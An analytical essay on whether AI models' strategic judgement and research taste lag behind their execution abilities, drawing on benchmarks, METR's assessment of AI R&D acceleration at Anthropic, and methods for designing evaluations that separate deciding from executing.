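The evidence from frontier models is mixed. Claude Fable 5 can carry out long software tasks but did clearly worse than safety researchers on *TASTE*. But models beat people at a business forecast in a test by Csaszar and two colleagues, described in *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026). Models, 346 managers and three investors with MBA training compared pairs of projects from a set of 30 live crowdfunding projects and judged which would raise more money. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked the winner in nearly four out of five pairs, while the best human results were about three out of five. Models with higher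 scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of academic knowledge with checkable answers, tended to forecast better. This suggests that ability on checkable questions carries over substantially to judgement, though broad knowledge may explain the link better than reinforcement learning does.

The three premises also imply that the gap depends on whether work can be scored quickly and reliably, rather than on whether it is execution or judgement. If so, models should choose well where their choices get such scores, and execute badly where no program can score the work, such as laying out a report so that readers find the main point. Models in TasteVal chose experiments well, which fits the first prediction. If the lack of feedback is the problem, training on the results of past decisions should also reduce the gap, and small models trained on journals' past decisions did improve.

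### When choosing went better than coding

On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, models scored higher at choosing among engineers' proposals for a job than at writing the code. This seems to contradict the argument that judgement lags behind execution.

The two scores aren't directly comparable, because a model can pick the right proposal by luck but can hardly write working code by luck. If a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, we can estimate how often it knows:

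share known = (score − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

In an invented example, a model writes working code for 30% of jobs and picks the right proposal for 45%. Whether it is better at choosing than at coding depends on how many proposals it is given.

| Proposals per job | Guessing rate | Share known |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | None |
| 4 | 25% | 27% |
| 10 | 10% | 39% |

The apparent advantage in choosing disappears with four proposals, but some of it remains with ten. The formula is a simplification, because a model that can rule out two bad proposals out of four has a 50% chance of guessing right between the other two. That partial knowledge is useful to an employer, but less useful than knowing which proposal is best.

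Even a real advantage at choosing wouldn't show that models have better judgement than people. Recognising a good solution is often easier than producing one, for people as well as models. If experienced engineers picked the right proposal 90% of the time and finished 35% of the coding jobs in the time allowed, the model in the example would be close to them at coding and far behind at choosing. Someone else also supplied the job and the proposals, so choosing between them tested only a small part of strategic judgement. SWE-Lancer is a good reason to doubt that models always choose worse than they execute, but its raw scores aren't enough to determine how the two abilities compare.

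### What experts know and models don't

Experts may choose better than AI systems simply because they know more about the situation. *Mean Articulation Machines* points out that training text leaves out much strategic knowledge, such as a firm's confidential plans, relationships of trust, and a chief executive's feeling that a market is about to change. Someone could type the plans into a prompt, but the feeling may come from years of experience that the executive can't put into words.

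If this explanation is right, models will catch up once they get the same information as the experts, without any change in their training. The crowdfunding tournament fits this prediction, because both sides worked from the same information and the models won. But most of the human participants were managers with general experience, not specialists in these products, so experience had less chance to help them. Csaszar says this isn't a "chess moment", partly because strategic foresight has no recognised champion for a machine to beat.

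*TASTE* is evidence that missing information doesn't fully explain the gap, because the models read the same proposals as the researchers and still did worse. However, the researchers could remember similar projects that had failed for reasons nobody published.

Agents can also find some of the missing context themselves. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible. This took about two hours, compared with the two or three days the company would normally expect. Claude could find the cause because it was in the system, but an agent couldn't discover this way that two departments stopped cooperating after an argument.

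### Longer tasks or harder ones

Strategic decisions often belong to projects that last months or years, so models may fail at them for the same reason they fail at any long task. In March 2024, according to Anthropic, Claude models could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later they could complete 12-hour tasks. If the time horizon (the length of task models can complete) keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 50-fold, from a work week to a work year, in about 20 months.

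On this view, models should become able to do judgement tasks at about the same time as execution tasks of the same length. Several results contradict this. Comparing two research proposals takes far less than a week, yet frontier models that could do much longer software tasks were close to guessing on *TASTE*. In SnyderBench, the same proposals won on design but lost on the choice of question, which a difference in length can't explain. Shortening the company simulation in CEO-Bench to 50 days didn't make it easy either.

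Judgement tasks might still be harder than execution tasks of the same length. But if "harder" just means that models fail more often, this doesn't explain why they fail. We would need to measure difficulty separately from model performance, for example by the share of experts who succeed.

### No agreed target

Graders of research questions often disagree, so models may have no consistent standard to learn. If this is the main problem, the gap between models and experts should disappear where experts agree, or where an actual result shows who was right.

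The gap in *TASTE* remained even where experts agreed with each other. It is smaller when judgement is scored against actual results. The best systems did at least as well as the humans they were compared with at predicting which research ideas would work, choosing experiments in TasteVal and forecasting crowdfunding. The battery-company simulation is an exception, though its score is debatable. Some of the apparent lag may therefore come from tests that reward agreement with experts.

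A strategic question may also have no single right answer. If two airlines follow the same advice to open a route, they compete for the same passengers. In the debate by Chatterji and colleagues, the strategy researcher Teppo Felin argues that strategy depends on who is acting and grows out of disagreement. *Can AI Do Strategy?* summarises the view of the sociologist James Evans, who thinks AI will do strategy well only if it helps expose useful disagreement within an organisation. On either account, a test with one correct choice for everyone would miss part of what good strategists do.

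### Renaming what AI can do

People may also stop calling something judgement once AI can do it. Smelser writes that people long considered strategic foresight a uniquely human strength. Now that models have beaten managers at one form of foresight, a sceptic could call that form mere prediction and say that real strategy is something else. If people always do this, the claim that AI lacks judgement will stay true whatever AI learns to do.

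Renaming would leave a pattern that no other explanation predicts. AI's scores on a fixed list of judgement tasks would keep rising, while people kept removing tasks from the list. The way to prevent this is to write the list down first. *Can AI Do Strategy?* offers one with four levels:

1. Forecasting what will happen if current trends continue.
2. Estimating the effects of familiar actions.
3. Working out what would happen if the firm did something it has never tried.
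4. Devising a new account of how a business could create value.

According to the essay, framing problems and composing theories at the highest level remain distinctly human. If an AI system later does this well, nobody can fairly claim that these tasks were never part of strategy. But there is no accepted test for the highest level.

Renaming doesn't explain all the evidence, because researchers had classed some of the failed tasks as judgement before they ran the test. The claim also isn't true by definition if strategic judgement includes dividing a limited budget between experiments, because TasteVal is then evidence against the claim.

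### A permanent limit or a delay

Russ McBride's *Mean Articulation Machines* attributes the limit to the architecture of language models. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and patterns common in its training text get most of the probability. The software that selects the words usually discards the least likely ones. McBride argues that this makes models excellent at expressing what most sources say and very poor at contradicting it.

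McBride's main example is the iPhone. In 2006 nearly everyone in the industry thought a phone needed physical keys or a stylus, a removable battery and a plastic screen. Apple rejected all of these at once. McBride thinks a language model trained on the text of 2006 would have proposed something like an improved BlackBerry. Felin similarly argues that a model trained on scientific texts up to 1633 would call Galileo's theory wrong. But most phone makers of 2006 and many scholars of 1633 made the same mistakes, so the examples compare an imagined machine with some of the most successful dissenters in history. Csaszar replies that people, too, can learn only from the past.

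McBride also cites an experiment in which models could decode a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places, a shift that is common online, but failed with shifts of 2 or 8, which follow the same rule. In another, which tested finding the best explanation for an observation, models scored about 45% in 2020 and 72% in 2025, compared with 96% for people. McBride sees this gap as a lasting weakness, but models closed about half of it in five years without abandoning the Transformer, the architecture that all current frontier models use.

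Newer results have overtaken some of McBride's evidence. He puts the best language models of 2025 at 50–65% on planning tests such as ALFWorld, where a model trained with reinforcement learning has since reached 77% without external search. He also argues that models can't produce breakthroughs that contradict an established belief, but OpenAI's multiplication algorithm contradicted one by beating the accepted limit on speed. His answer to such cases is that a person can tell a model to reject a belief but must first know which belief to reject. He therefore makes a more convincing case that models can't choose which belief to doubt than that they can't work out the consequences of doubting it.

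Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between what is common in the training text and what a model produces. Suppose a model tries an unusual method once in a thousand attempts, and only that method passes the tests. In 10,000 attempts, the method appears about ten times and earns a reward each time, so training makes it more likely. Without a reliable test, training has no way to favour good unusual ideas over bad ones. McBride's limit is then much the same as the lack of feedback, and better feedback could reduce it without a new architecture.

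Anthropic thinks research taste may simply arrive later than other abilities. It points out that AI systems have already learned to explain why a joke is funny, work out what other people believe and solve linguistic riddles, but this list leaves out any skills that AI still lacks. The company also reports that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another Claude, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The staff chose what to work on, so this is better evidence about solving vague problems than about choosing them. Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's training methods and architectures can produce the judgement needed to choose problems.

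If McBride is right, models should stay poor at choosing problems until someone builds a different kind of model, whereas if Anthropic is right, they should improve later, much as they did at coding. SnyderBench gives some support to each view. Claude Fable 5.1 beat Snyder's papers on the choice of question, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit. But some of OpenAI's strongest models did worse than weaker ones, so general progress doesn't reliably improve this choice. A delay currently looks more likely than a fixed limit, but the evidence doesn't show how long it would last.

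## Whether fast execution can make up for weak judgement

An AI laboratory with fast, cheap agents can test many ideas that people would never have time for. It might therefore make good progress even if it chooses badly what to test. A simple model has two terms:

progress = number of attempts × average value of an attempt

Suppose a team runs 100 experiments a year, each worth one unit of progress on average. Agents then take over and run 400 a year, but they choose experiments less well, so each is worth half a unit on average. Progress still doubles, from 100 units a year to 200.

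But the attempts have to differ from each other. Chen and colleagues found that models' research ideas cover a narrower range than people's. If half of the 400 experiments only repeated the other half, the team would have 200 useful experiments worth half a unit each, for a total of 100 units, the same as it started with.

### Where more attempts stop helping

In AI research, an experiment often means training a new model, which is expensive. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes researchers who constantly run into limits on how many experiments they can afford. If a laboratory has a budget B of computing power, each experiment uses c, and the average experiment is worth v, then

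progress = (B / c) × v

Writing the code faster changes none of these terms. If agents choose half as well on the same computing budget, the laboratory makes half the progress, however quickly they work. Doubling v has the same effect as doubling the budget, so taste multiplies what a laboratory gets from its scarce computing power. If Claude Opus 5.5's efficiency of 2.3 in TasteVal carried over to full-scale experiments, it would be worth more to a laboratory than faster coding.

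AI 2027, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, treats coding and taste separately for this reason. Its *Takeoff Forecast* defines a "superhuman coder" as a system that lets a company use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers. Each agent must do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. The definition leaves out having ideas and deciding which to test first. The forecasters expect sharply diminishing returns from such a system unless the choice of experiments also improves, because hardware and the wait for results would limit research.

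The budget isn't entirely fixed, however. A company can shift computing power from customers to research, and agents can lower c by making the training code run faster. Both changes allow more experiments, which can partly make up for weak judgement.

More attempts also help less when nobody can tell good results from bad ones. Suppose 1% of an agent's ideas work and 5% of an expert's do. A quick test passes every idea that works, but also 5% of those that don't.

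| | Agent | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas tested | 1,000 | 200 |
| Working ideas found | 10 | 10 |
| Useless ideas that pass the test | About 50 | About 10 |
| Share of passing ideas that work | 17% | 51% |

The agent makes up for its weaker judgement by testing five times as many ideas, so it finds just as many good ones. But someone now has to check 60 ideas instead of 20, and if each check needs a large training run, the compute needed per attempt becomes a problem again. Mathematics largely avoids this because a proof checker accepts almost no false proofs.

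Some decisions allow only one attempt. A company that puts most of a year's computing power into a single training run can't try four designs and keep the best. The blog post's "strategically superhuman" agents would have to make decisions like this well, because conflicts with rivals and wars rarely allow a second attempt. Fast execution can still help by making it possible to test each design on a small scale first. That works only if small trials predict the large result, which wasn't fully true in Anthropic's project on weak supervision.

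### The part that stays slow

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. If agents do 90% of the work ten times faster (p = 0.9, s = 10), the whole goes 1 / (0.1 + 0.09) = 5.3 times faster. Even if they did their share instantly, the remaining tenth would take as long as before, so the whole could go at most ten times faster.

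Suppose people keep only the choice of direction, which Anthropic describes as a "single-digit fraction" of the work. The ceiling on the overall speedup then depends heavily on whether that fraction is closer to 1% or 9%.

| Share of work people keep | Rest done 10 times faster | Rest done 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

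Speeding up execution makes judgement a larger part of the remaining work. In the example with p = 0.9 and s = 10, choosing a direction took 10% of the time at first and takes 53% afterwards, so managers will be tempted to shorten it. If people spend half as long choosing, the whole process becomes 7.1 times faster than it was originally, instead of 5.3 times. But this is worthwhile only if the average value of their projects falls by less than about 26%, since 5.3 / 7.1 = 0.74. Amdahl's law measures only time, so it gives the same speedup even if the projects are useless.

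When execution speeds up, the slowest step can be reviewing the work rather than choosing a direction. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and human code review became a new bottleneck. The company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also says its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than it can pursue, so choosing among them has become more important.

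Scientists outside the companies have to wait for journals to review their work. Iyer's *Does AI speed up research?* puts the average peer review at more than 100 days. If a study takes 200 days and its review takes 100, doing the study instantly would make the whole process only three times faster. A team can start its next study while it waits, so the delay slows each result more than it reduces the team's total output. The delay matters most when each study depends on the one before.

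### Small steps and low apples

Anthropic argues that weak taste may not hold AI research back much, because "eureka" moments like the Transformer and mixture-of-experts models (which use only some parts of the network for each input) come years apart. Between them, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at this kind of work.

The argument that fast execution can make up for weak judgement is plausible for the months between major ideas. Someone still has to decide which of twenty broken things to fix first, but a bad choice does little harm if agents can fix the other nineteen the same week. The argument is weaker over a decade. If one idea in a thousand brings half of all progress, the average value of an attempt depends mostly on whether anyone tries that idea. More attempts help only if some of them are unusual, and the models'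 experiments in TasteVal were not.

Anthropic says that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never acquired good research taste. Under Amdahl's law, this is possible only if people's share of the work keeps shrinking. If people always did 5% of the work, the overall speed-up would level off at 20 times, however fast Claude did the rest. As people's share shrinks, each human decision has to direct more work, so a bad decision wastes more of it.

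*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. The robot takes every apple up to a certain height, including some that people missed, but it can't reach the rest. Iyer's essay, which draws on this model, says that in March 2026 agents could improve leading algorithms by about as much as a professional would in a week. Looser readings of the evidence put it at about a month. A second run adds far less than another week's work, because the first has already made the improvements within the agent's reach.

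Iyer concludes that AI lacks the taste to find groundbreaking ideas and that taste is the main limit on how much AI can speed up research. The first conclusion doesn't follow from the model, which describes where agents stop but not which ability they lack. An agent may fail to reach groundbreaking ideas because it can't write the difficult code they require, or because it runs out of computing power.

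The gains can also be large before agents stall. An agent that does the equivalent of one week's work on one algorithm does 100 weeks' work across 100 algorithms, and a laboratory has many pieces of code that nobody has had time to improve. Each new model can then make slightly harder improvements. If a new model arrives every two months, a series of one-time jumps will look much like steady progress, at least until the remaining improvements are too hard for any of the models.

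### Taste goes out of date

We can think of research as exploration, or trying things to find out what happens. Taste is then a feel for which experiments will be informative, and people build it mostly by running experiments. It also goes out of date, so a researcher who learned what works on small models may have the wrong instincts about large ones.

Faster execution could make judgement worse. Suppose a researcher gains 10 units of taste a month, and 10% of their existing stock becomes obsolete each month as the field progresses. The stock settles at 100 units, where gains equal losses. If agents make the field move five times as fast and the researcher still gains 10 units a month, half of the stock becomes obsolete each month and it settles at 20 units. If the value of an experiment is proportional to taste, the laboratory runs five times as many experiments, each worth a fifth as much,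 so their total value is unchanged.

This is the worst case, because it assumes that the researcher learns no more from five times as many results. Someone who learned in proportion to the results would gain 50 units a month and stay at 100. A real researcher is probably somewhere in between, since agents can run experiments overnight but a person still needs time to read the results.

Models learn a lot of their taste from textbooks and papers, but these describe the field as it was. To keep up, a model has to learn from new experiments, and many copies could in principle share what they learn. Whether fast execution eventually produces good judgement therefore depends on how quickly taste goes out of date and how much a model learns from each experiment. Nobody has measured either well.

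### Twice the speed at Anthropic

The best evidence from a working laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

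Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true overall figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

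METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause.

A doubling of progress may require much more than a doubling of researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her calculation has three steps:

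1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. To raise the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra assumes that algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(work × computing power). With the same computing power, discovering things two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work.
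3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the work has to speed up further, perhaps to about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure of ten, though people often overestimate how much AI helps them. If Cotra is right, speed does make up for a lack of other things, but ten times the work yields only twice the progress. In her second step, choosing experiments twice as well would double the rate of discovery, the same gain as quadrupling the work.

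Her tenfold figure covers everything researchers do, including thinking. If people still did 5% of the work at their old speed, agents would have to do the rest 19 times faster to make the whole process ten times faster. If people did 9%, agents would have to be 91 times faster, and at 10% no speed would be enough. So either AI also helps people choose directions faster, people's share of the work is very small, or the tenfold figure is too high.

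METR's assessment is good evidence that a laboratory can speed up before its AI has expert judgement. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. The doubling, if real, came from people and agents working together.

A doubling of Anthropic's progress doesn't show that speed made up for weak judgement. Progress would double if Anthropic ran four times as many experiments that were each half as valuable, but also if it ran the same number and chose ones that were twice as valuable. Claude already suggests next steps to researchers, so some of the gain may come from better choices. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence of progress comes from tasks with clear answers. A company could double its pace on these tasks while its models'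 judgement improved no faster than before.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an unredacted version might not settle the matter. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears most directly on whether human judgement is holding research back. To separate speed from judgement, Anthropic would have to publish how many experiments it ran before and after October 2025, and what share of them improved a model.

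## How to test judgement separately from execution

Anthropic's figures don't distinguish speed from judgement, because the same people and agents both chose and ran the experiments. An evaluator can separate the two by having one participant make the decisions and another carry them out.

### Who decides and who executes

People or an AI system can make the decisions, and either can carry them out, which gives four conditions. In this invented example, each number is the average value of the finished projects, on a scale from 0 to 100.

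| | People execute | AI executes |
|---|---|---|
| People decide | 60 | 80 |
| AI decides | 45 | 68 |

The AI working alone beats people working alone by 68 to 60. An evaluator who ran only those two conditions would probably conclude that the AI was better at the whole job. Yet its decisions are worse than people's in both columns. They cost 15 points when people execute (45 instead of 60) and 12 points when the AI executes (68 instead of 80). Its execution is better by 20 points when people decide and by 23 when the AI decides. Averaging each pair gives

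effect of AI decisions = (−15 − 12) / 2 = −13.5

effect of AI execution = (20 + 23) / 2 = +21.5

The effects add up to 8 points, the AI's lead when it works alone. An end-to-end score measures only this total, so it can't distinguish the system in the table from one that chooses exactly as well as people and executes 8 points better. Both would score 68, but letting people make the decisions would add 12 points to the first system's score and nothing to the second's.

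The number of points lost to the AI's decisions also depends slightly on who executes them, with 15 lost in one case and 12 in the other. This could happen if the AI tends to choose projects that suit its own skills. An evaluator should therefore report both losses as well as their average.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, found that 61% tested an ability made up of several parts, and recommends measuring each part separately. TasteVal fills the right-hand column of the table, since an AI agent executes everyone's decisions. Si, Yang and Hashimoto's follow-up fills the left-hand column, since researchers carried out ideas from both people and models. The two studies used different tasks, so we can't combine their results.

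When the work is split, the executor can distort the measurement of judgement by quietly improving a poor plan or misunderstanding a good one. Jaffe and Sherburn used AI monitors to check every instruction before the coding agent saw it and every report before the researcher read it. Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well with the split as without it, but the confidence interval includes a loss of about 30%.

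Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, measured how much an agent improves when it is given better decisions but its ability to execute stays the same. A small agent attempted 41 software tasks and succeeded 14.6% of the time. That rose to 39% when the researchers gave it notes on which direction to take at important points. The notes also told the agent where those points were. None of the three conditions used notes from an untrained model, so part of the gain may have come from knowing where the points were rather than from the advice on direction.

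### Three standards of correctness

Scoring a decision requires some standard for what a good decision is. Tests use expert opinion, later outcomes or a simulator's score.

| Standard | Time to get an answer | Can it show that AI judges better than experts? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | Days | No | Rewards the experts' shared mistakes |
| Later outcomes | Hours to years | Yes | Luck |
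| Simulator score | Minutes to hours | Only in the simulated world | Leaves out much of the real one |

An AI system with better judgement than the experts would sometimes disagree with them, and a test that measures agreement with experts would count each disagreement as an error. Suppose a test has many pairs of proposals and uses one expert's choices as the answer key. On 80% of the pairs, each expert has a 90% chance of picking the better proposal. On the other 20%, the experts share a mistaken belief, perhaps that a fashionable method will work, and each has a 90% chance of picking the worse proposal. Apart from that belief, their mistakes are unrelated.

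| Judge | Agrees with the answer key | Picks the better proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 82% | 74% |
| Model that always gives the experts' usual answer | 90% | 80% |
| Judge who is always right | 74% | 100% |

The perfect judge scores lowest, and the imitator scores higher than the experts. If the experts' mistakes were completely unrelated, a perfect judge would score above the agreement ceiling, as in the earlier calculation for *TASTE* (87% against 77%). But a model that had learned the experts' usual answers could score just as high, so even then a high score wouldn't be evidence of superhuman judgement.

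The ceiling is uncertain. Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten pairs and had to choose which extra pairs to drop. Different choices would have put the ceiling anywhere from 70% to 82%. One of the ten researchers also supplied 38 of the 92 answers, so a model could raise its score considerably by sharing that person's preferences.

Agreement is still useful for finding poor judgement, because a model that often disagrees with confident experts is probably making mistakes. Recordings of the researchers' discussions also show which disagreements an outcome could settle. About 23% of disagreements came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, which running the experiment would help resolve. Another 21% came from different views on how to weigh a project's importance, novelty and chance of success, which no experiment can resolve.

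Pan and colleagues built Taste-Bench, a benchmark of 502 decisions, and used outcomes to determine the correct answers. Some decisions come from two attempts at the same task that began alike and then took different directions, one of which succeeded. Others come from cases where an agent abandoned one direction and later succeeded with another. A model is given the record up to the decision and has to pick the direction that worked. Its answer counts only if it is correct with the options in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%.

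The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. Models averaged 62% when a decisive fact was already in the record, but only 21% when the answer depended on substantial later work. Giving two of the models more time to reason didn't help. This may be because the models couldn't foresee the later work, or because nobody could have.

Outcomes can reveal superhuman judgement because they don't depend on experts' opinions. But one outcome is weak evidence about a decision. Suppose direction A works 70% of the time and direction B 40%. If we try each once, only B succeeds in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of cases, and only A succeeds in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. If we keep only these cases, the answer key favours the worse direction in 22% of them. With ten attempts at each, this falls to about 6%. Pan and colleagues had AI judges discard cases in which the result didn't clearly follow from the decision, which probably removes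 some of these errors.

Large decisions rarely allow ten attempts, and even ten often aren't enough to show who has better judgement. If one investor picks projects that succeed 30% of the time, another picks projects that succeed 20% of the time, and each funds ten, the better investor will have more successes only about 60% of the time. They will tie 18% of the time, and the worse investor will have more successes 22% of the time.

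A simulator removes most of this luck, because an evaluator can repeat the same decision hundreds of times. A simulator can also show whether AI beats people, if people play under the same conditions. But a high score may only reflect knowledge of the simulator. In CEO-Bench, for example, simple rules beat every model after the researchers had tuned those rules on the simulation itself.

### How many comparisons a test needs

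Many tests of judgement are too small for the conclusions people draw from them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score s on n independent questions, each marked right or wrong, as

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

A score of 60% on 92 pairs has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92), or 5.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 50% to 70%, so a model with this score might be guessing or might be close to the experts.

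The formula assumes the pairs are independent, but the 92 pairs in *TASTE* come from only 50 proposals, so a model that misjudges one proposal can get as many as ten pairs wrong. Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions about each passage. If doing so doubled the standard error here, the interval would run from about 40% to 80%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Messing, who found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40–60% too small, which would make the true standard errors about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as the reported ones.

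Evaluators can calculate the necessary size before they start. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of questions two models must both answer as

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / d²

Here d is the difference between the two models' true scores, and σ² is the variance of the difference between their results on a single question. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For models with true scores of 60% and 50% and unrelated mistakes, σ² = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.49, and N is about 385. Comparing a single model with a fixed guessing rate of 50% takes about half as many questions, because the guessing rate has no sampling error.

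| Comparison | Independent pairs needed |
|---|---|
| Model at 60%, against a guessing rate of 50% | 194 |
| Models at 60% and 50%, unrelated mistakes | 385 |
| Models at 60% and 50%, results with a correlation of 0.5 | 193 |
| Model at 60% and experts at 77%, unrelated mistakes | 114 |
| Model at 82% and experts at 77%, unrelated mistakes | 1,020 |

Showing that a model is far below the experts takes far fewer pairs than showing that it is slightly above them. Giving everyone the same questions also reduces the number needed, because models tend to do badly on the same ones. Kotawala found that accounting for this typically cut the required number by more than half on a public leaderboard.

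Even a very large test can fail to separate models with similar scores. MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, has 12,032 questions, but Kotawala found that this was too few to reliably separate four of the nine pairs of adjacent models in its top ten, or six of the nine after allowing for questions on the same subject. Only 16% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review, which covers papers up to 2024, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

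We can do the same calculation for the four conditions in the invented example. Suppose the values of individual projects have a standard deviation of 30 points. Detecting the average loss from the AI's decisions, 13.5 points, would take about 39 projects in each condition, which a laboratory could realistically run. Detecting a 3-point difference in that loss between human and AI executors would take more than 3,000 projects in each condition, which is not realistic.

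### Running the rejected experiments

A test based on outcomes usually covers only the projects that someone chose to carry out. Kanke avoided this in *rTaste* by having every proposal carried out. In October, six models each read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, predicted whether each would reach a target the model had set, and ranked them. Each model did this once as a single researcher and once as a team of agents. A separate AI executor then attempted all the experiments, and three AI auditors judged the results.

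The models produced 415 experiments, of which the AI judges rated 194 as sound, valuable and new. The models were less good at choosing among them. Their top choice was also the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but taking the experiment the model wrote first did about as well. The top choice was no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

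The models predicted the results better than a simple base rate did, but their own reading and searching didn't measurably help. A fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five written plans was about as accurate.

Letting each model set its own target made the success rates hard to compare. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol set strict targets and reached 25% of them, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 52% of theirs. On one paper, four sets of proposals included the same test, and all four results supported the hypothesis. Three sets required a difference of 5 percentage points, so their tests counted as successes, but the fourth required 8, so its test counted as a failure. A fair comparison needs the same measure of success for every model.

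The choice of executor mattered too. The auditors judged 18% of the experiments run by Opus 5.5 to be unsound, compared with 3% of those run by GPT-6.1 Sol. Kanke alternated the executors between papers, so no model had all its proposals run by the same one. If each model had run its own proposals, differences in execution like this would have looked like differences in judgement.

*rTaste* had no human participants and didn't use its rankings to choose which experiments to run. Kanke suggests giving agents and human researchers the same fixed budget to divide among their own proposals, and letting the agents revise their choices after seeing the first results.

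### What else could affect the score

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that a score can be valid evidence for one conclusion and not for another. Tests of strategic judgement face two general threats to validity, which the paper takes from the psychologist Samuel Messick: scores may depend on something other than the ability in question, or the test may leave out part of that ability.

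If a model has read how projects turned out, it can choose between them from memory instead of using judgement. The best remedy is to use unpublished projects, or ones so recent that no model has trained on the results. Kanke, for example, used papers that had been public for at most about nine weeks. Evaluators can also keep the projects secret, as TasteVal does with its tasks, or ask each model what it knows about a project's outcome and drop any project whose outcome it recalls.

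Hindsight is harder to avoid. Kanke's auditors rated the value of each experiment after seeing its result, and they ranked sound experiments higher when the predicted event had occurred, mostly because the evidence was clearer. Two people checked a sample of Taste-Bench's questions, and 98.8% of their clear preferences matched the answer key, but they had just seen which direction succeeded, which may have influenced their preferences. One panel should therefore rate each project's importance before it starts, and a separate panel should measure the results without knowing who chose the project.

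AI judges may also favour work that resembles their own. In *rTaste*, an agent's ranking agreed more with judges from the same company than with judges from other companies, even though nobody told the judges which model had written the proposals. Hiding names isn't enough if models from one company share preferences. Human judges, or models from companies with no entry in the test, would be safer. Rewriting every proposal in the same format would also help, because a judge might recognise a model's style.

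A weak human baseline makes any model look good. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, evaluators should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Effort matters as much as qualifications. The researchers in *TASTE* had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, much less than a laboratory would spend before committing several months of work. Participants should have enough time, and their pay should depend partly on how well their choices turn out.

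The comparison also depends on how evaluators summarise the human results. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of three equally skilled people will score about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean on average, so a model could match the typical expert and still lose to the best of three. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks evaluators to justify comparing the model's average with a different statistic for people. Reporting both the average and the best human result avoids the problem.

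Giving everyone the same list of options leaves out a large part of strategic judgement, because a good strategist may notice that every option on the list is poor. Letting participants add their own proposals fixes this but mixes two skills. We can separate them with

value of choice = average value of own proposals + gain from choosing among them

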